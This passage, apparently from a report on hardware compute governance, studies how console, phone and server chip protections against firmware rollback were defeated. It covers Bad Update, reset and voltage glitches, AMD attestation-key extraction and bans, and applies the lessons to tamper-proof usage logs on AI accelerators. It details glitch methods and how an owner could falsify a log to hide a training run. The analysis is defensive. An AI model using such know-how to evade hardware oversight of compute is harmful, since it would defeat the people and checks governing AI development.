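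This is another case of rollback, since the console accepted a signed program that was authentic but old. Microsoft had fuse counters for its bootloaders and system versions but no minimum version for these small programs. An accelerator may accept similar programs, such as factory tests, diagnostic tools and repair programs, and each needs a version number that the chip checks against a minimum.

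icode4.coffee estimates that the exploit succeeds about 35% of the time and can take 20 minutes. The owner has to run it again whenever the console restarts. Free60 describes a later way of launching it that takes about two minutes. These delays matter much less to someone who needs the exploit only long enough to read a key than to someone who wants to play a game.

### Which of the two Xbox 360 counters held

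Bad Update also let owners test the Xbox 360's two fuse counters. In *Downgrading to Older Kernels/Dashboards with Xbox 360 Bad Update*, ceilingtilefan (2025) claimed that owners could return to older system versions but not to an older second bootloader. Below the guide, several owners posted test results that support the first part of this claim. One of them, realsuperstar64, tried many versions on one console that had been running 17559.

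| Older system version | Result on that console |
|---|---|
| 4532 and 4548 | Not tried, because newer bootloaders reject them |
| 4552 to 7371 | Those tried started, with a disc drive error |
| 8498 | Started |
| 8955 to 14717 | Those tried did not start |
| 15574 and 16203 | Started |

The lockdown counter, which counts system updates, can't explain the failures in the middle of the table, because both older and newer versions booted with the same fuses burnt. Some combinations of bootloader and system version apparently don't work together, but nobody in the discussion established why. The disc drive error occurred because newer drive firmware did not work with the old systems, and installing older drive firmware fixed it.

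These are hobbyists' reports from a handful of consoles, but a successful start is easy to recognise, and at least two people returned different models to version 15574. The results also make sense given how the lockdown counter works. Bad Update lets the owner read the console's key, and the owner's software can then prepare an old system with a stored number that matches the fuses. This is presumably the same method that owners had used since 2007.

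The evidence that the bootloader counter prevented downgrades is less direct. ceilingtilefan says there is no way to downgrade the bootloader, and nobody in the discussion reports doing it. Every successful test kept the console's existing bootloader and changed only what came after it. This is expected from the design, because Microsoft signs the number that the console compares with this counter.

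The surviving counter still had some value because it prevented a return to the bootloaders that accept versions 4532 and 4548, whose hypervisor flaw had allowed a much more convenient hack. The newer bootloaders block both versions with a list that owners can't remove without invalidating Microsoft's signature.

The outcome is discouraging for log counters because they must rely on the device's own key, as the lockdown counter did. One flaw in an accelerator's newest firmware could therefore make its usage log worthless without affecting its version floor.

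### What to ask about the code before the check

Someone judging an accelerator should first ask for a list of all the code that runs before the fuse check and everything that can send data to that code. The amount of code matters, but the number of inputs probably matters more. NVIDIA's and Qualcomm's flaws were both basic mistakes in handling a length, in a part of the boot ROM that a normal start barely uses. A vendor that describes its boot ROM as small should also be able to say whether it left out memory protections to keep it small, as NVIDIA seems to have done.

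The vendor should also be able to say who has reviewed this code and whether they saw the exact version in the silicon. Secrecy has been a poor substitute for review, since Temkin worked from a boot ROM that researchers had extracted from a chip and reverse-engineered. An open design such as Caliptra lets outsiders look for mistakes before manufacture, when they are still easy to correct. But the review also has to cover what each chip maker adds around the open part, including its recovery mode. Even careful review has limits, since the person who eventually broke the Xbox 360's hypervisor was impressed by it.

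It also matters whether the vendor can correct the boot ROM after sale, who can authorise a correction, and what happens to a chip whose owner declines it. If the patch fuses are locked at the factory, a mistake in the boot ROM will last as long as the chip. The seriousness of such a mistake depends on what the owner would gain from it. If the log's key and counter are in a separate processor that measures the work itself, an owner who exploited the main processor's boot ROM could run unapproved software, but the log would still record the hours.

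## Resisting reset and voltage glitches

A boot ROM with no bugs can still malfunction if the owner disturbs the chip's power or reset line at the right moment. ReSwitched listed such a glitch as the other way to get past the Nintendo Switch's fuses. Glitches have since defeated the security of consoles, server processors and a chip used in cars, usually by changing the result of one decision.

### How a disturbance changes a decision

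A processor works in steps set by a clock. During each step its transistors switch and signals travel along its wires, and at the next tick it stores whatever values have arrived. Transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage, so if the supply drops for an instant, some signals arrive late and the processor stores a wrong value or misreads an instruction. It usually has no way to detect the error, so it keeps running. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues, 2021) lists flipped bits, corrupted instructions and skipped instructions among the results.

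The voltage drop must be deep enough to cause an error but not so deep that the chip crashes. In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, Buhren and Krachenfels (2021) lengthened the drop on AMD processors until most starts failed instead of succeeding. The useful errors occurred in the narrow range of durations between mostly successful and mostly failed starts.

A reset glitch cuts short the signal that normally clears the whole processor. The reset begins but doesn't finish, and the processor continues its program with some of its values damaged.

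Comparisons are natural targets for glitches because secure boot reduces its calculations to a single yes-or-no result. An attacker who cannot forge a signature only needs to make the processor get that result wrong. The processor typically compares two values, jumps to an error routine if they differ, and otherwise continues. If a glitch makes it skip the jump, it continues as though the check had passed. The check for whether the fuse count is too high for the firmware ends in the same kind of jump, so skipping it lets old firmware start even though the fuses remain burnt.

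Requiring an exact match gives a little protection against glitches. If a glitch made a Switch read its fuse count as zero, the bootloader would find too few burnt fuses, try to burn the missing ones and reset. A log counter also requires an exact match, so a random misreading would normally make the chip reject the log. This doesn't help if the glitch makes the chip skip the step that accepts or rejects the log.

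### The Xbox 360 reset glitch

By 2011, an Xbox 360 with current software had no known weakness that let its owner run unsigned code. According to Free60's *The Xbox 360 reset glitch hack*, all earlier hacks needed one of the two system versions with the hypervisor flaw, and newer bootloaders refused to start those versions. A hacker called GliGli then found that a very short reset pulse, sent while the processor was running slowly, changed what the program did. He timed the pulse for when one bootloader compares the hash of the next bootloader with the expected value. When the glitch worked, the console accepted a bootloader that the owner had altered.

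Each glitch attempt succeeded about 25% of the time. Older models usually started within 30 seconds, though a start could take a few minutes. The console was supposed to stop retrying after five failures, but a separate controller counted them, and Microsoft had not signed that controller's firmware. Owners changed the firmware so that the console kept restarting until the glitch worked.

Microsoft could not use fuses to retire the vulnerable bootloader on the slimmer models. It had split the second bootloader into two parts, and the part that owners attacked did not check the fuses that mark old bootloaders as revoked.

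Positive Labs' *Xbox 360 security in details* later explained why the pulse was so effective. The comparison and the jump both worked correctly, but the pulse disturbed an instruction that handled the comparison's result, leaving a zero in its place. In this program, zero meant "no difference". If the program had used an unlikely number instead, this error would probably have stopped the console.

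Reliability depended on how far owners could slow the processor, since a slower processor gives a pulse more time to hit the right instruction. Owners could slow older models 128-fold. At first, the only known method for slim models slowed the processor about threefold, and a successful start could take several minutes. Circuit diagrams that surfaced around 2021 showed a way to slow slim models 640-fold. The Positive Labs researcher used it to move the whole attack into the console's own controller, which made the modchip unnecessary. This version, RGH3, makes about one attempt per second and usually starts a slim console straight away.

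### A glitch aimed at the fuse counter

All of those versions attacked a hash check. R-JTAG, a product from the modchip maker Team Xecuter, instead used a glitch to get past the fuse comparison and start a retired bootloader that was vulnerable to an older attack. R-JTOP, by a developer called Dr.Schottky, later did the same with the stronger slowdown.

Glitches defeated the check that compares the Xbox 360's bootloader counter with its fuses. The software exploit Bad Update could not get around this counter because Microsoft signs its number, but the signature does not stop a glitch from making the processor get the comparison wrong. The owner has to repeat the glitch every time the console starts, which is why R-JTAG was sold as a modchip.

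R-JTAG and R-JTOP are the clearest evidence in this record that a glitch can defeat a version counter. Attackers have rarely targeted fuse counters, probably because bypassing a signature or hash check gains them more. Skipping a fuse check lets them run only old firmware that the manufacturer signed, whereas skipping a signature check lets them run any program.

### Later Switch consoles and the Tegra X2

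Voltage glitches also helped researchers defeat secure boot on the first Switch. The console's boot ROM hides most of its code just before starting the first bootloader. Bittner and colleagues report that several researchers used a glitch to skip the instruction that hides the code. They could then read it, which helped reveal a software flaw that owners could exploit without a glitch. Other researchers used a glitch to skip the signature check on the bootloader.

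The boot ROM in later consoles lacks the USB flaw, so their owners turned to modchips. Bittner and colleagues cite a Switch implant by Team Xecuter as proof that a small added circuit can deliver a voltage glitch whenever the console starts. An implant that runs the owner's program instead of Nintendo's bootloader also avoids the fuse comparison.

NVIDIA strengthened the boot ROM in a revised Switch processor, codenamed Mariko. Bittner and colleagues read leaked source code for it, which contained most of the software countermeasures that experts recommend. They did not attack the chip, so their paper is evidence that NVIDIA knew of the threat but does not show whether the countermeasures stopped it.

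They attacked the Tegra X2 (T186) instead, the successor to the chip in the original Switch. Temkin believed it was the first Tegra without the USB flaw. Tesla used it for driver assistance, and Mercedes used it in infotainment systems. Its boot ROM contains a hidden loader for NVIDIA's testing. The loader runs any program it receives, without requiring a signature, but the boot ROM starts it only if certain fuses mark the chip as a test unit.

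These fuses record a factory setting rather than a version, but as in a rollback check, the processor reads some fuses and decides whether to branch. A glitch at either of two decisions sent the processor into the hidden loader. The researchers' equipment tried different glitch settings automatically, and the glitch first worked after about eight hours. Once the researchers had narrowed the range of settings, it worked reliably in under ten seconds and usually in under two.

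The loader gave the researchers full control of the boot processor. Some keys that the chip hides during a normal start also stayed readable, and the researchers could use them to decrypt the next bootloader. NVIDIA repeated the experiment and confirmed that the weakness affects this chip and earlier ones. The company says all newer Tegra chips have countermeasures.

An accelerator will probably have factory modes too, since its maker has to test each chip and investigate those that fail. A mode that can read the log's key or change the log should require a signed command as well as the right fuse setting. Better still, the chip could erase the key before it enters the mode.

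### AMD's secure processor

AMD's EPYC server processors are among the chips in this record that most resemble an AI accelerator. Each contains a secure processor that starts before the main cores, manages the keys that encrypt customers' data in memory, and signs attestation reports about the machine. AMD promises cloud customers that this protects them even from data centre administrators, who have physical access to the hardware.

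Buhren and Krachenfels attacked the secure processor in three generations, Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3. Its boot ROM loads a public key from flash memory and compares the key's hash with a stored value. The researchers put their own key in the flash memory and glitched the comparison, so the boot ROM accepted firmware they had signed. The processor sends voltage requests to a regulator on the server's main board, and the researchers lowered the voltage by sending the regulator false requests. The attack required only a microcontroller for about $30 and a flash programmer for about $12.

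AMD had prepared for stolen keys by tying the attestation key on Zen 3 to the versions of the chip's firmware. Customers could then refuse reports signed with the key of an outdated version, which amounts to a version floor that outsiders enforce. The chip calculates the key from a secret in its fuses, using a hash function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. For a component numbered *v*, it applies the hash 255 − *v* times:

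- Version 255 uses the secret as it is.
- Version 8 hashes it 247 times.
- Version 7 hashes it 248 times.

Someone who steals the value for version 7 can hash it once more to get the value for version 6, but cannot use it to compute the value for version 8. A flaw in old firmware therefore does not reveal the keys of the repaired firmware.

The glitch defeated this scheme because the researchers could choose the version number of their own firmware. They chose 255, so the boot ROM gave them the value at the start of the chain, from which they could calculate all the others. This gave them valid attestation keys for every possible firmware version on that chip. An accelerator that derived its log key in the same way would have the same problem.

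### The expected wait

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and a restart takes *t* seconds, an attacker needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so the expected wait is *t*/*p*. On AMD's processors a restart took 3.14 seconds. With the best settings for Zen 3, the success rate was 0.129%:

3.14 ÷ 0.00129 ≈ 2,430 seconds, or about 41 minutes.

Buhren and Krachenfels report an average wait of 46.5 minutes for this processor. For Zen 1, with a success rate of 0.197%, the formula gives 27 minutes, but they report 13.5. They explain that the successes were not evenly spread over time. The Zen 3 rate is based on only six successes, but the formula is accurate enough to distinguish a wait of minutes from a wait of days.

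If the attempts are independent, 37% of attackers still haven't succeeded after the average time of 41 minutes, but only 5% still haven't after two hours.

The number of tries per second matters as much as the success rate. Bittner and colleagues point out that a glitch that works 1% of the time but can be tried hundreds of times per second is better than one that works 10% of the time at three tries per second. The first takes an average of half a second to succeed at 200 tries per second, while the second takes over three seconds.

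A 41-minute wait at each start would make a games console nearly useless to someone who switches it on every evening, but a server that restarts once a month would lose about 0.1% of its time. The equipment can also work unattended.

A usage log is even more favourable to the attacker, because one successful glitch may be enough, whereas a modchip that bypasses a version floor has to succeed every time the device starts. Suppose the owner restores last month's log and glitches the check that would reject it. The chip accepts the old log and, when it next saves it, calculates a new tag with the current count, as in Trusted Firmware's scheme for protecting stored data. The shortened log is now valid, so the next start needs no glitch.

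A designer could make this harder by having the chip compare the log with the fuses again before every save. The owner would then also have to glitch the chip while it is running, and a failed attempt might crash a training job. But the comparison would need to use the tag on the stored copy, because the chip's working memory would already contain the false log.

If the glitch also reveals the log's key, as it did with AMD's attestation keys, later false logs take no glitching at all.

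### Two glitches in one start: the Xbox One

Microsoft designed the Xbox One to withstand physical attacks, and it did so for longer than any other console in this record. Pure Xbox's *The Day Has Finally Arrived* (2026) says it took more than 12 years for anyone to properly hack it. In March 2026, the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented an attack called Bliss, which TechSpot describes as the first public and reproducible breach of the console's hardware defences.

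The target was the boot ROM of the console's security processor. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* says that the ROM holds only about 19 kilobytes of code and that Microsoft had reviewed it heavily. The processor checked two different signatures on the next program, detected errors in the instructions it fetched, and kept programs out of each other's memory. It also had no working debugging port and waited random lengths of time to make its actions hard to predict.

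According to Schneier, reset glitching did not work on this console, so Gaasedelen glitched the supply voltage instead. He could not see inside the chip, so he inferred what it was doing from its power consumption, the signals on its pins and the timing of its fuse reads. The fuse reads, which are part of the defence, also helped him time the glitch.

The first glitch made the processor skip the loop that turns on its memory protection. The second disturbed the copying of data from flash memory, so that the processor jumped to data Gaasedelen had supplied and ran it as a program. Each glitch worked about 1% of the time, and both had to work during the same start, which happened about once in 10,000 attempts with good settings. Finding those settings took campaigns of about 100,000 to several million restarts.

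If a restart took three seconds, roughly as long as on AMD's processors, 10,000 attempts would take a little over eight hours and a million would take 35 days. Whoever develops the attack would do the longer search. Later attackers could start from known settings, though they might have to adjust them for each console.

Both glitches took effect before the processor had derived its keys or enforced a signature, and neither targeted a fuse check. The attacker's program therefore controlled everything that followed, including any version check in later firmware.

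Particle.news' *Voltage-Glitch Hack Cracks the Original 2013 Xbox One’s Boot ROM* reports that the attack works only on the 2013 model, not on the later Xbox One S or Xbox One X. The attacker solders a microcontroller to the board and removes some of the board's capacitors. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* calls the attack impractical for widespread use. That is fair for players, but an eight-hour wait would not deter someone trying to hide a month-long training run.

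The table shows what each attack disturbed.

| Attack | What the glitch disturbed | Was it a fuse check? | Success rate or time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox 360 reset glitch and RGH3 | Hash check on the next bootloader | No | About 25% per try in 2011 |
| R-JTAG and R-JTOP | Fuse check on the bootloader version | Yes, a version counter | No figure published with the account |
| Tegra X2 | Check for a factory test mode | Yes, but not a counter | About 8 hours at first, then under 10 seconds |
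| AMD secure processor | Hash check on a public key | No | 0.13% to 0.20% per try |
| Xbox One | Memory protection, then a memory copy | No | About 1 in 10,000 per try |

### Repeated checks and hidden timing

Checking twice can make the attack take much longer. If a glitch defeats one check 1% of the time and each restart takes three seconds, the expected wait is five minutes. If the attacker needs two independent glitches, the success rate falls to 0.01% and the expected wait rises to just over eight hours. With three, it is about 35 days.

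These figures assume that no single error can defeat more than one check. If the program reads the fuse count once, saves it and compares the saved number three times, one wrong reading spoils all three comparisons, so the chip has to read the fuses again before each comparison. Harrison and colleagues recommend repeating both readings and decisions, with a random delay before each repetition so that an attacker cannot predict when it will happen.

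If a check can happen at any of fifty moments, a glitch at a fixed moment hits it about one-fiftieth as often. But the attacker can avoid this by finding a signal that the chip gives off after the delay and timing the glitch from that signal. Gaasedelen evidently found good enough signals despite the Xbox One's delays.

Removing such signals is therefore worthwhile. On the Tegra X2, the researchers at first knew only that the check happened some time before a much later stage of startup, and trying every possible moment once would have taken about 8.5 days. After they found a way to make the chip produce an earlier signal, it took about eight minutes.

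Other defenses require only small changes to the program. The values that stand for "passed" and "failed" can differ in many bits, so that a single flipped bit does not turn one into the other. Bittner and colleagues also recommend checking that each loop has finished as intended. Such a check might have caught the early Xbox One glitch, which skipped a loop, although an attacker could try to glitch the check too.

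### What Microsoft changed on the Xbox 360

Microsoft first responded to the reset glitch with an update that added random delays and repeated checks to the second bootloader. Harrison and colleagues report that this closed the weakness in the new bootloader. Owners instead defeated the rollback defence. They used a factory start-up mode and a weakness in the encryption to return to a bootloader without the changes, where the glitch still worked.

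Microsoft next changed the circuit board. Attackers had been timing their pulses by signals that reported the console's progress through start-up, so Microsoft removed the wires that carried them. The processor still produced the signals on pins near its edge, and someone soon sold a plastic clip that touched those pins. Attackers had also been using a clock circuit to slow the processor. Microsoft moved that circuit into another chip, but attackers found it there too.

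On the last revision of the console, known as Winchester, Microsoft switched off the progress signals inside the processor. Positive Labs says the inputs for slowing the processor are also disabled in retail units, and describes the revision as immune to the reset glitch. Harrison and colleagues mention speculation that Microsoft also added a filter to the reset line, which would ignore pulses too short to be a genuine reset.

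This is good evidence that the combination worked, but it doesn't show which change mattered most. Removing the progress signals alone would probably not have been enough, because Positive Labs made a glitch work without them on earlier models, though with a low success rate. Owners also had less reason to attack the last revision when they could buy an older console cheaply. In 2025, Bad Update further reduced their need for a glitch, because it works without one.

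### Sensors, sturdier boards and limits on attempts

A voltage monitor stops the chip when it detects a sudden drop in the supply voltage. Smartcards commonly have one. NVIDIA has patented a version for larger chips, in which circuits on one power supply monitor the voltage on another, so that a glitch on one supply does not also disable the circuit that should detect it. Both laboratory teams think this is promising but warn that some glitches may cause an error without triggering the monitor.

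Protecting the link between the processor and its regulator would do little to stop voltage glitches. The people who attacked AMD's chips used that link because it was convenient, and Buhren and Krachenfels expect that an attacker could replace the regulator instead. Building the regulator into the chip would prevent both attacks, but an attacker can still cause errors from outside with a strong electromagnetic pulse.

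After the Tegra X2 attack, NVIDIA suggested covering sensitive parts of the board with tough resin or metal, and building capacitors into the board, where an attacker can't remove them. These measures slow down someone who has to modify many boards, but Bittner and colleagues note that an attacker interested in a single chip could move it to a specially made board. Resin also helps protect an accelerator because an inspector can see whether someone has removed it.

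Designers can also make each attempt slower. If AMD's secure processor waited one minute at every start, the expected time to a successful glitch on Zen 3 would rise from 41 minutes to more than 13 hours. Console owners would not tolerate such a delay, but it would barely affect an accelerator that restarts once a month. The chip would have to enforce the delay in hardware, because an attacker could use a glitch to skip a delay set in software.

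A limit on failed starts would be stronger. At a success rate of 0.129% per attempt, an attacker limited to 100 attempts would have a 12% chance of success. The Xbox 360 had a limit of five, but owners could rewrite the firmware that enforced it. An accelerator could record each attempt in a fuse before making the check, and allow normal use only if the check passes. But this would use up fuses quickly, and the attacker might keep the fuse from burning. Honest operators would also lose chips to repeated power faults.

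### How much the surviving models prove

In 2024, Harrison and colleagues concluded that the latest consoles, with a strong design and careful implementation, had no known weaknesses to modchips. They counted the Xbox One among the successes. Gaasedelen's attack came more than a year later, so their finding no longer supports the claim that the original Xbox One's design is secure against glitches.

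No one has published a break of this kind for the later Xbox One models. Microsoft may have strengthened their boot ROM or hardware, but the reports don't identify a change that stops the attack. The 2013 model went more than 12 years before someone publicly broke it, and the newer models have had less time and probably less attention. The lack of a published break is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how they would fare against a well-funded team.

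Someone judging an accelerator should therefore ask for glitch test results. If a vendor reports no success in 100,000 attempts under the same conditions, the true success rate is probably below about 0.003%. At three seconds per attempt, an attacker would then need at least 28 hours on average to succeed. But the result applies only to the settings the vendor tried. The Xbox One attack needed good settings to succeed even once in 10,000 attempts, and a tester using slightly different timing could have restarted the console 100,000 times without finding the vulnerability.

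## Noticing a defeated counter from outside: bans, attestation and prosecution

When a local fuse check fails to stop a rollback, the vendor can still act against owners who want to use its servers. The server can require a device to attest to its identity and firmware, and refuse service if the attestation fails. This doesn't repair the counter or stop the old firmware from running, but the vendor may detect the rollback and be able to penalize the owner.

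Preventing a rollback, detecting it and making it costly are separate results, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Outcome | What happens | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Prevented | The old firmware or log does not work | Capable attackers with the device in hand tried and failed |
| Detected | It works, but someone else finds out | A test on devices known to be modified, with a count of those missed |
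| Made costly | It works, but the owner loses something | Prices, lost services, penalties, and sales before and after |

A ban is evidence of detection and cost. It is no evidence of prevention, because the console must already have done something forbidden.

### What Nintendo's server asks a Switch

Every Switch has its own certificate, a file signed by Nintendo that identifies the console. The server that checks it rejects any request without a valid certificate, according to documentation from Pretendo Network, which builds replacements for Nintendo's online services. Owners can't create a certificate without Nintendo's signing key, so they can only get another by copying one from another Switch.

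Since version 5.0.0, the console also has to answer a challenge. It reports to the server which master key it uses, and the server sends back a random value that expires after one minute. The console computes a keyed checksum over this value, its system version and other details. If the checksum is right, the server issues a token that lasts a day. Otherwise it returns an error, with separate errors for a console that needs an update and one that Nintendo has banned.

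The random value is a nonce, so old answers can't be reused. According to Pretendo Network, the change also stopped people from claiming to run an unreleased version. But a correct answer shows only that whoever computed it had the right master key, and the boot ROM flaw in early consoles let owners read the keys. As documented for versions up to 18.0.0, the request contains neither a fuse count nor a measurement of the code that started the console. A Switch running version 18.0.0 with 11 burnt fuses would look normal to this server, although Nintendo's own boot software would have burnt 19.

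Nintendo's check on games is stronger. SciresM, a well-known Switch hacker, described it in a 2018 post summarised in TorrentFreak's *Nintendo Switch Piracy is “Unstoppable”*. A digital game comes with a ticket, signed by Nintendo, that identifies the game, the console and the account that bought it. The server can compare the console named in the ticket with the certificate of the connecting console. In an extract reproduced in Tsai's *Nintendo’s Method for Detecting Online Switch Piracy*, SciresM says that a mismatch leads to a ban and that Nintendo "perfectly prevents online piracy here". SciresM had studied the console's software, so the post is good evidence of what the console sends but weaker evidence of how the server responds.

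This check can still work when the console is completely compromised, because the key that signs tickets is never stored on it. However, the check detects copied games, not firmware rollbacks. If an owner rolls back the firmware and plays only games bought for that console, all the tickets are genuine and the check finds nothing wrong.

Copied cartridges are harder to detect from outside. Each cartridge has a unique certificate, and a copy carries the same certificate as the original. CGMagazine (2018) relayed reports that Nintendo sometimes banned the copied cartridge's certificate but not the console. If only one person uses the certificate, its use looks normal in the server's records. Android Authority reports that people who played backups of their own games on the first Switch generally escaped bans.

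### The Xbox Live bans of 2009

In November 2008, Microsoft warned owners of modified Xbox 360s that they would lose access to Xbox Live, its online service. A year later it carried out the threat on a large scale. The only figure Microsoft gave, reported in The Register's *Microsoft boots modders off Xbox Live* (2009), was "a small percentage" of more than 20 million members.

Much larger, precise-sounding numbers circulated. Kotaku traced a figure of one million to the magazine InformationWeek, and Digital Trends gave industry estimates of 600,000 to one million. *Amid Class Action Suit Reports, Microsoft Defends Xbox Live Modded Console Bans* (Alexander, 2009) reports that Marc Whitten, who ran Xbox Live, denied the higher figure but offered no other. "A small percentage" could describe either number, since 600,000 is 3% of 20 million and one million is 5%. EFF, a digital rights organisation,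 thought the number was still large because so many banned consoles had appeared on resale sites. That inference is reasonable, but resale listings can't show how many consoles were banned.

Even an exact count of bans would leave the detection rate unknown, because nobody knows how many modified consoles Microsoft missed. Suppose it correctly banned 600,000. That would be 86% of all modified consoles if there were 700,000, but only 20% if there were three million. Owners of the missed consoles had good reason to keep quiet. Whitten called the bans "a cat and mouse game", as Engadget's *Whitten* (2009) reports.

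The bans are also poor evidence that Microsoft could recognise a rolled-back system. Microsoft said it was targeting consoles modified to play pirated games. Owners could make a console play them by changing the disc drive's firmware, which left the fuse counters and the console's own software untouched. Xbox Live's terms, according to EFF, allowed Microsoft to send data or programs to a console to look for unauthorised modifications, but the company did not say which modifications it could find.

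The effect on owners is better documented. Banned consoles could still be used offline but not online, and Alexander describes a rise in second-hand listings that mentioned a ban. An owner could pass some of the loss on to a buyer, or all of it if the buyer didn't know about the ban.

### Faster bans, and mistaken ones, on the Switch 2

In 2025, Nintendo banned Switch 2 consoles whose owners had used a MIG cartridge, which loads game copies from a memory card. Android Authority reports that inserting one and trying to load a game could trigger a ban, even if the owner had bought the game. The ban applied to the console, not the owner's Nintendo account. BGR's *Nintendo Just Banned A Ton Of Switch 2 Consoles* reports that the ban remained after a factory reset, although offline games still ran.

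A Switch 2 owner who is banned from Nintendo's servers loses online matches and, according to Notebookcheck, access to the online shop, game updates and game-key cards, which are cartridges that require a download. Notebookcheck also reports that people who bought used consoles inherited bans, including one who had bought from Walmart.

These bans don't show whether Nintendo can detect a defeated fuse counter, because the MIG cartridge played games for the first Switch on a console whose own protections were still intact. As late as September 2026, nobody had publicly jailbroken the Switch 2, according to *Did Nintendo Ban Your Switch 2 This Weekend?* (Parreno, 2026).

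That same month, Nintendo banned an unknown number of Switch 2 consoles by mistake. Reports began on September 5. The owners saw an error code that Nintendo describes as a permanent ban, but many were back online by September 7. One support agent initially blamed illegal software, according to International Business Times Australia's *Nintendo Lifts Wave Of Switch 2 Console Bans After Reported System Fault*. Support staff later attributed the bans to a server fault. Nintendo had made no public statement when GamesRadar+'s *Sudden wave of Switch 2 online bans* appeared, so this explanation rests on customers' accounts of what they had heard.

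False positives matter most when few owners cheat. Suppose a check catches 90% of modified devices and wrongly flags one in a thousand unmodified ones. Among a million devices, the results would be as follows.

| Modified devices | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 990 | 10% |
| 100 | 90 | about 1,000 | 92% |

The same check therefore gives fairly reliable bans in the first case and mostly false accusations in the second. A vendor needs an appeal process for honest owners and another way to examine flagged devices. International Business Times Australia reports an earlier case in which Nintendo banned a Switch 2 owner who had unknowingly bought cloned cartridges. Nintendo lifted the ban within hours after the owner sent photographs of the cartridges and the original sales listing.

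### Attestation on Android phones

Android attestation addresses a gap in the Switch's challenge by reporting how the phone started. An app's server sends a nonce, and the phone's secure hardware produces a signed certificate that contains the nonce, the Android version, the date of the security patches, the result of Verified Boot and whether the bootloader is locked. The server checks the signature through a chain of certificates that ends with Google. Many apps use Play Integrity, a Google service that turns such signals into a verdict on the phone. A banking app can refuse to run if the verdict is poor.

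This can detect a rollback that the phone permits. If an owner installs an older Android version and the start-up code is intact, the phone reports the older patch date, and the server can reject it. An owner who uses a software flaw only to unlock the bootloader may also fail the check, because the phone reports that it is unlocked.

Attestation is less reliable after someone has compromised the boot chain. The secure hardware gets the phone's version and lock state from the code that starts the phone. An owner who controls that code early enough may be able to supply false values, which the secure hardware then signs. The resulting attestation would still have a genuine signature and a fresh nonce. Whether this works on a particular phone depends on which values the secure hardware can verify independently.

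An owner can also extract the attestation key from one phone and use it to sign statements for another. Google can revoke a key that it knows has leaked, but many older phones share one attestation key across a large batch so that services can't use it to track individual phones. Revoking that key also makes phones in the batch that nobody tampered with fail attestation. Newer phones can receive separate, short-lived certificates from Google, so it can more easily cut off one phone without affecting the others.

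Google does not appear to publish how many compromised phones these checks catch or miss. The glitch attack on AMD's server processors is still the clearest demonstration of what a compromise can do. A customer given a report signed with one of the stolen attestation keys could not have told from the signature that anything was wrong.

### Staying offline, borrowing an identity and hiding the change

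The simplest way to avoid a ban is never to connect the console to the internet. Nintendo can't treat an offline console as suspicious, since many honest owners play offline for months. An accelerator's overseer could instead require a report every week and ask for an explanation when one is missing.

Some Switch owners keep a second copy of the system on a memory card, run modified software from it offline, and go online only with the untouched system in the console's internal storage. As long as they keep the two systems separate, only the untouched one connects to the server. Some Xbox 360 owners also hid a modification, by disguising an altered disc drive as the original.

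Lifehacker Australia reports that owners of a banned 3DS, Nintendo's earlier handheld, could get back online with a fake token, but that the Switch's certificates prevented this. The owner of a banned Switch needs the certificate of another real console, and the sharing can be detected if the two consoles connect from different places. If the other console is broken or permanently offline, only one console connects with the certificate, so there is no conflict to detect. The owner must still find another console, so the certificate makes evading a ban harder even when it fails to reveal the deception.

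On July 30, 2018, Nintendo also added similar checks on game tickets to the older 3DS, according to *Application Authorization (Switch/3DS)*, a wiki page by ScotttheAnimator1979 based on SciresM's post. Nintendo could do this because the change was partly on the server and partly in replaceable software, whereas it could not have added new fuses that way.

Detection was often quick when owners did go online. Nintendo Insider describes one person who could not connect within days of first using SX OS, a product for running copied games and unofficial software on a Switch. But that report came from an owner who noticed a ban and complained. Someone who used SX OS for years without a ban would have had little reason to post about it.

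### The case against Team Xecuter

SX OS came from Team Xecuter, which also made the R-JTAG modchip. United States prosecutors charged Gary Bowser and others over the business, and police arrested Bowser in late 2020. There were 11 felony counts, according to a law blog at York University. In 2022 a court sentenced Bowser to 40 months in prison. He left prison in 2023 but still owed Nintendo $14.5 million, according to *Nintendo видалила з GitHub майже 150 репозиторіїв для злому Switch*, a Ukrainian news report from GSMinfo.

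That is a severe penalty for a seller, and it probably deterred some others. No one appears to have published sales figures from before and after the case, so it is unknown whether overall sales of such devices fell. The trade didn't end, though. Cybernews' *Nintendo scores $4.5M win against Switch piracy kingpin* reports that in September 2026 a court in The Hague ordered another seller to stop offering devices that bypass the Switch's protections, with a penalty of €10,000 a day, up to €500,000, if he disobeyed.

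Free designs also made buyers less dependent on companies like Team Xecuter. One such project, Picofly, provides modchip firmware for a cheap, general-purpose microcontroller. In November 2026, Nintendo asked the code-sharing site GitHub to remove it. Nintendo named one repository in its notice, but GitHub disabled a network of 144 repositories, according to HeadTopics' *任天堂、Switch改造チップ用リポジトリ144件をGitHubで削除*. GSMinfo says the removed material included firmware for SX Core and SX Lite, two of Team Xecuter's modchips, and that some copies of Picofly remained elsewhere on GitHub.

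Prosecution works best when many owners depend on a few identifiable sellers. Most console owners could not have developed a modchip themselves, so stopping a seller could reduce the number of modified consoles even though the technical flaw remained. But the owner of a large accelerator cluster could have its own engineers defeat the counter and keep the method secret. Investigators might then have no product to buy as evidence, no public seller to arrest, and no drop in sales to measure.

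## Estimating how long protection lasts and what a break costs

Any estimate of how long a lock lasts depends on published breaks, because outsiders can't count the ones that owners keep secret. For devices released since 2011, the first public break came from 13 months to more than 12 years after launch, and some devices have not had one.

### What counts as a break

The Switch 2 went on sale in June 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers discover Nintendo Switch 2 exploit one day after launch* describes how David Buchanan made an ordinary program on the console display his own graphics. In October 2026, Sammy Hajhamid released its first jailbreak, which let owners run unapproved software inside parts of the operating system. VICE's *Nintendo Switch 2 Jailbreak Surfaces Online and Allows Mario Kart World Mods* reports that the jailbreak did not control the kernel and stopped working at every restart.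 Nintendo had patched it by November. NewsBreak's *Switch 2 Firmware 23.5.0 Has Apparently Been Hacked* reports that a later claim that someone had hacked the patched version was a false alarm.

The Switch 2 therefore lasted one day, 16 months or at least 17 months, depending on what counts as a break. The relevant break for a version floor is one that lets an owner start firmware the maker has retired or never approved, and no one has publicly done that on a Switch 2. By that definition, the original Xbox One lasted until 2026, although Prado notes that researchers published a software exploit for part of its system in 2024.

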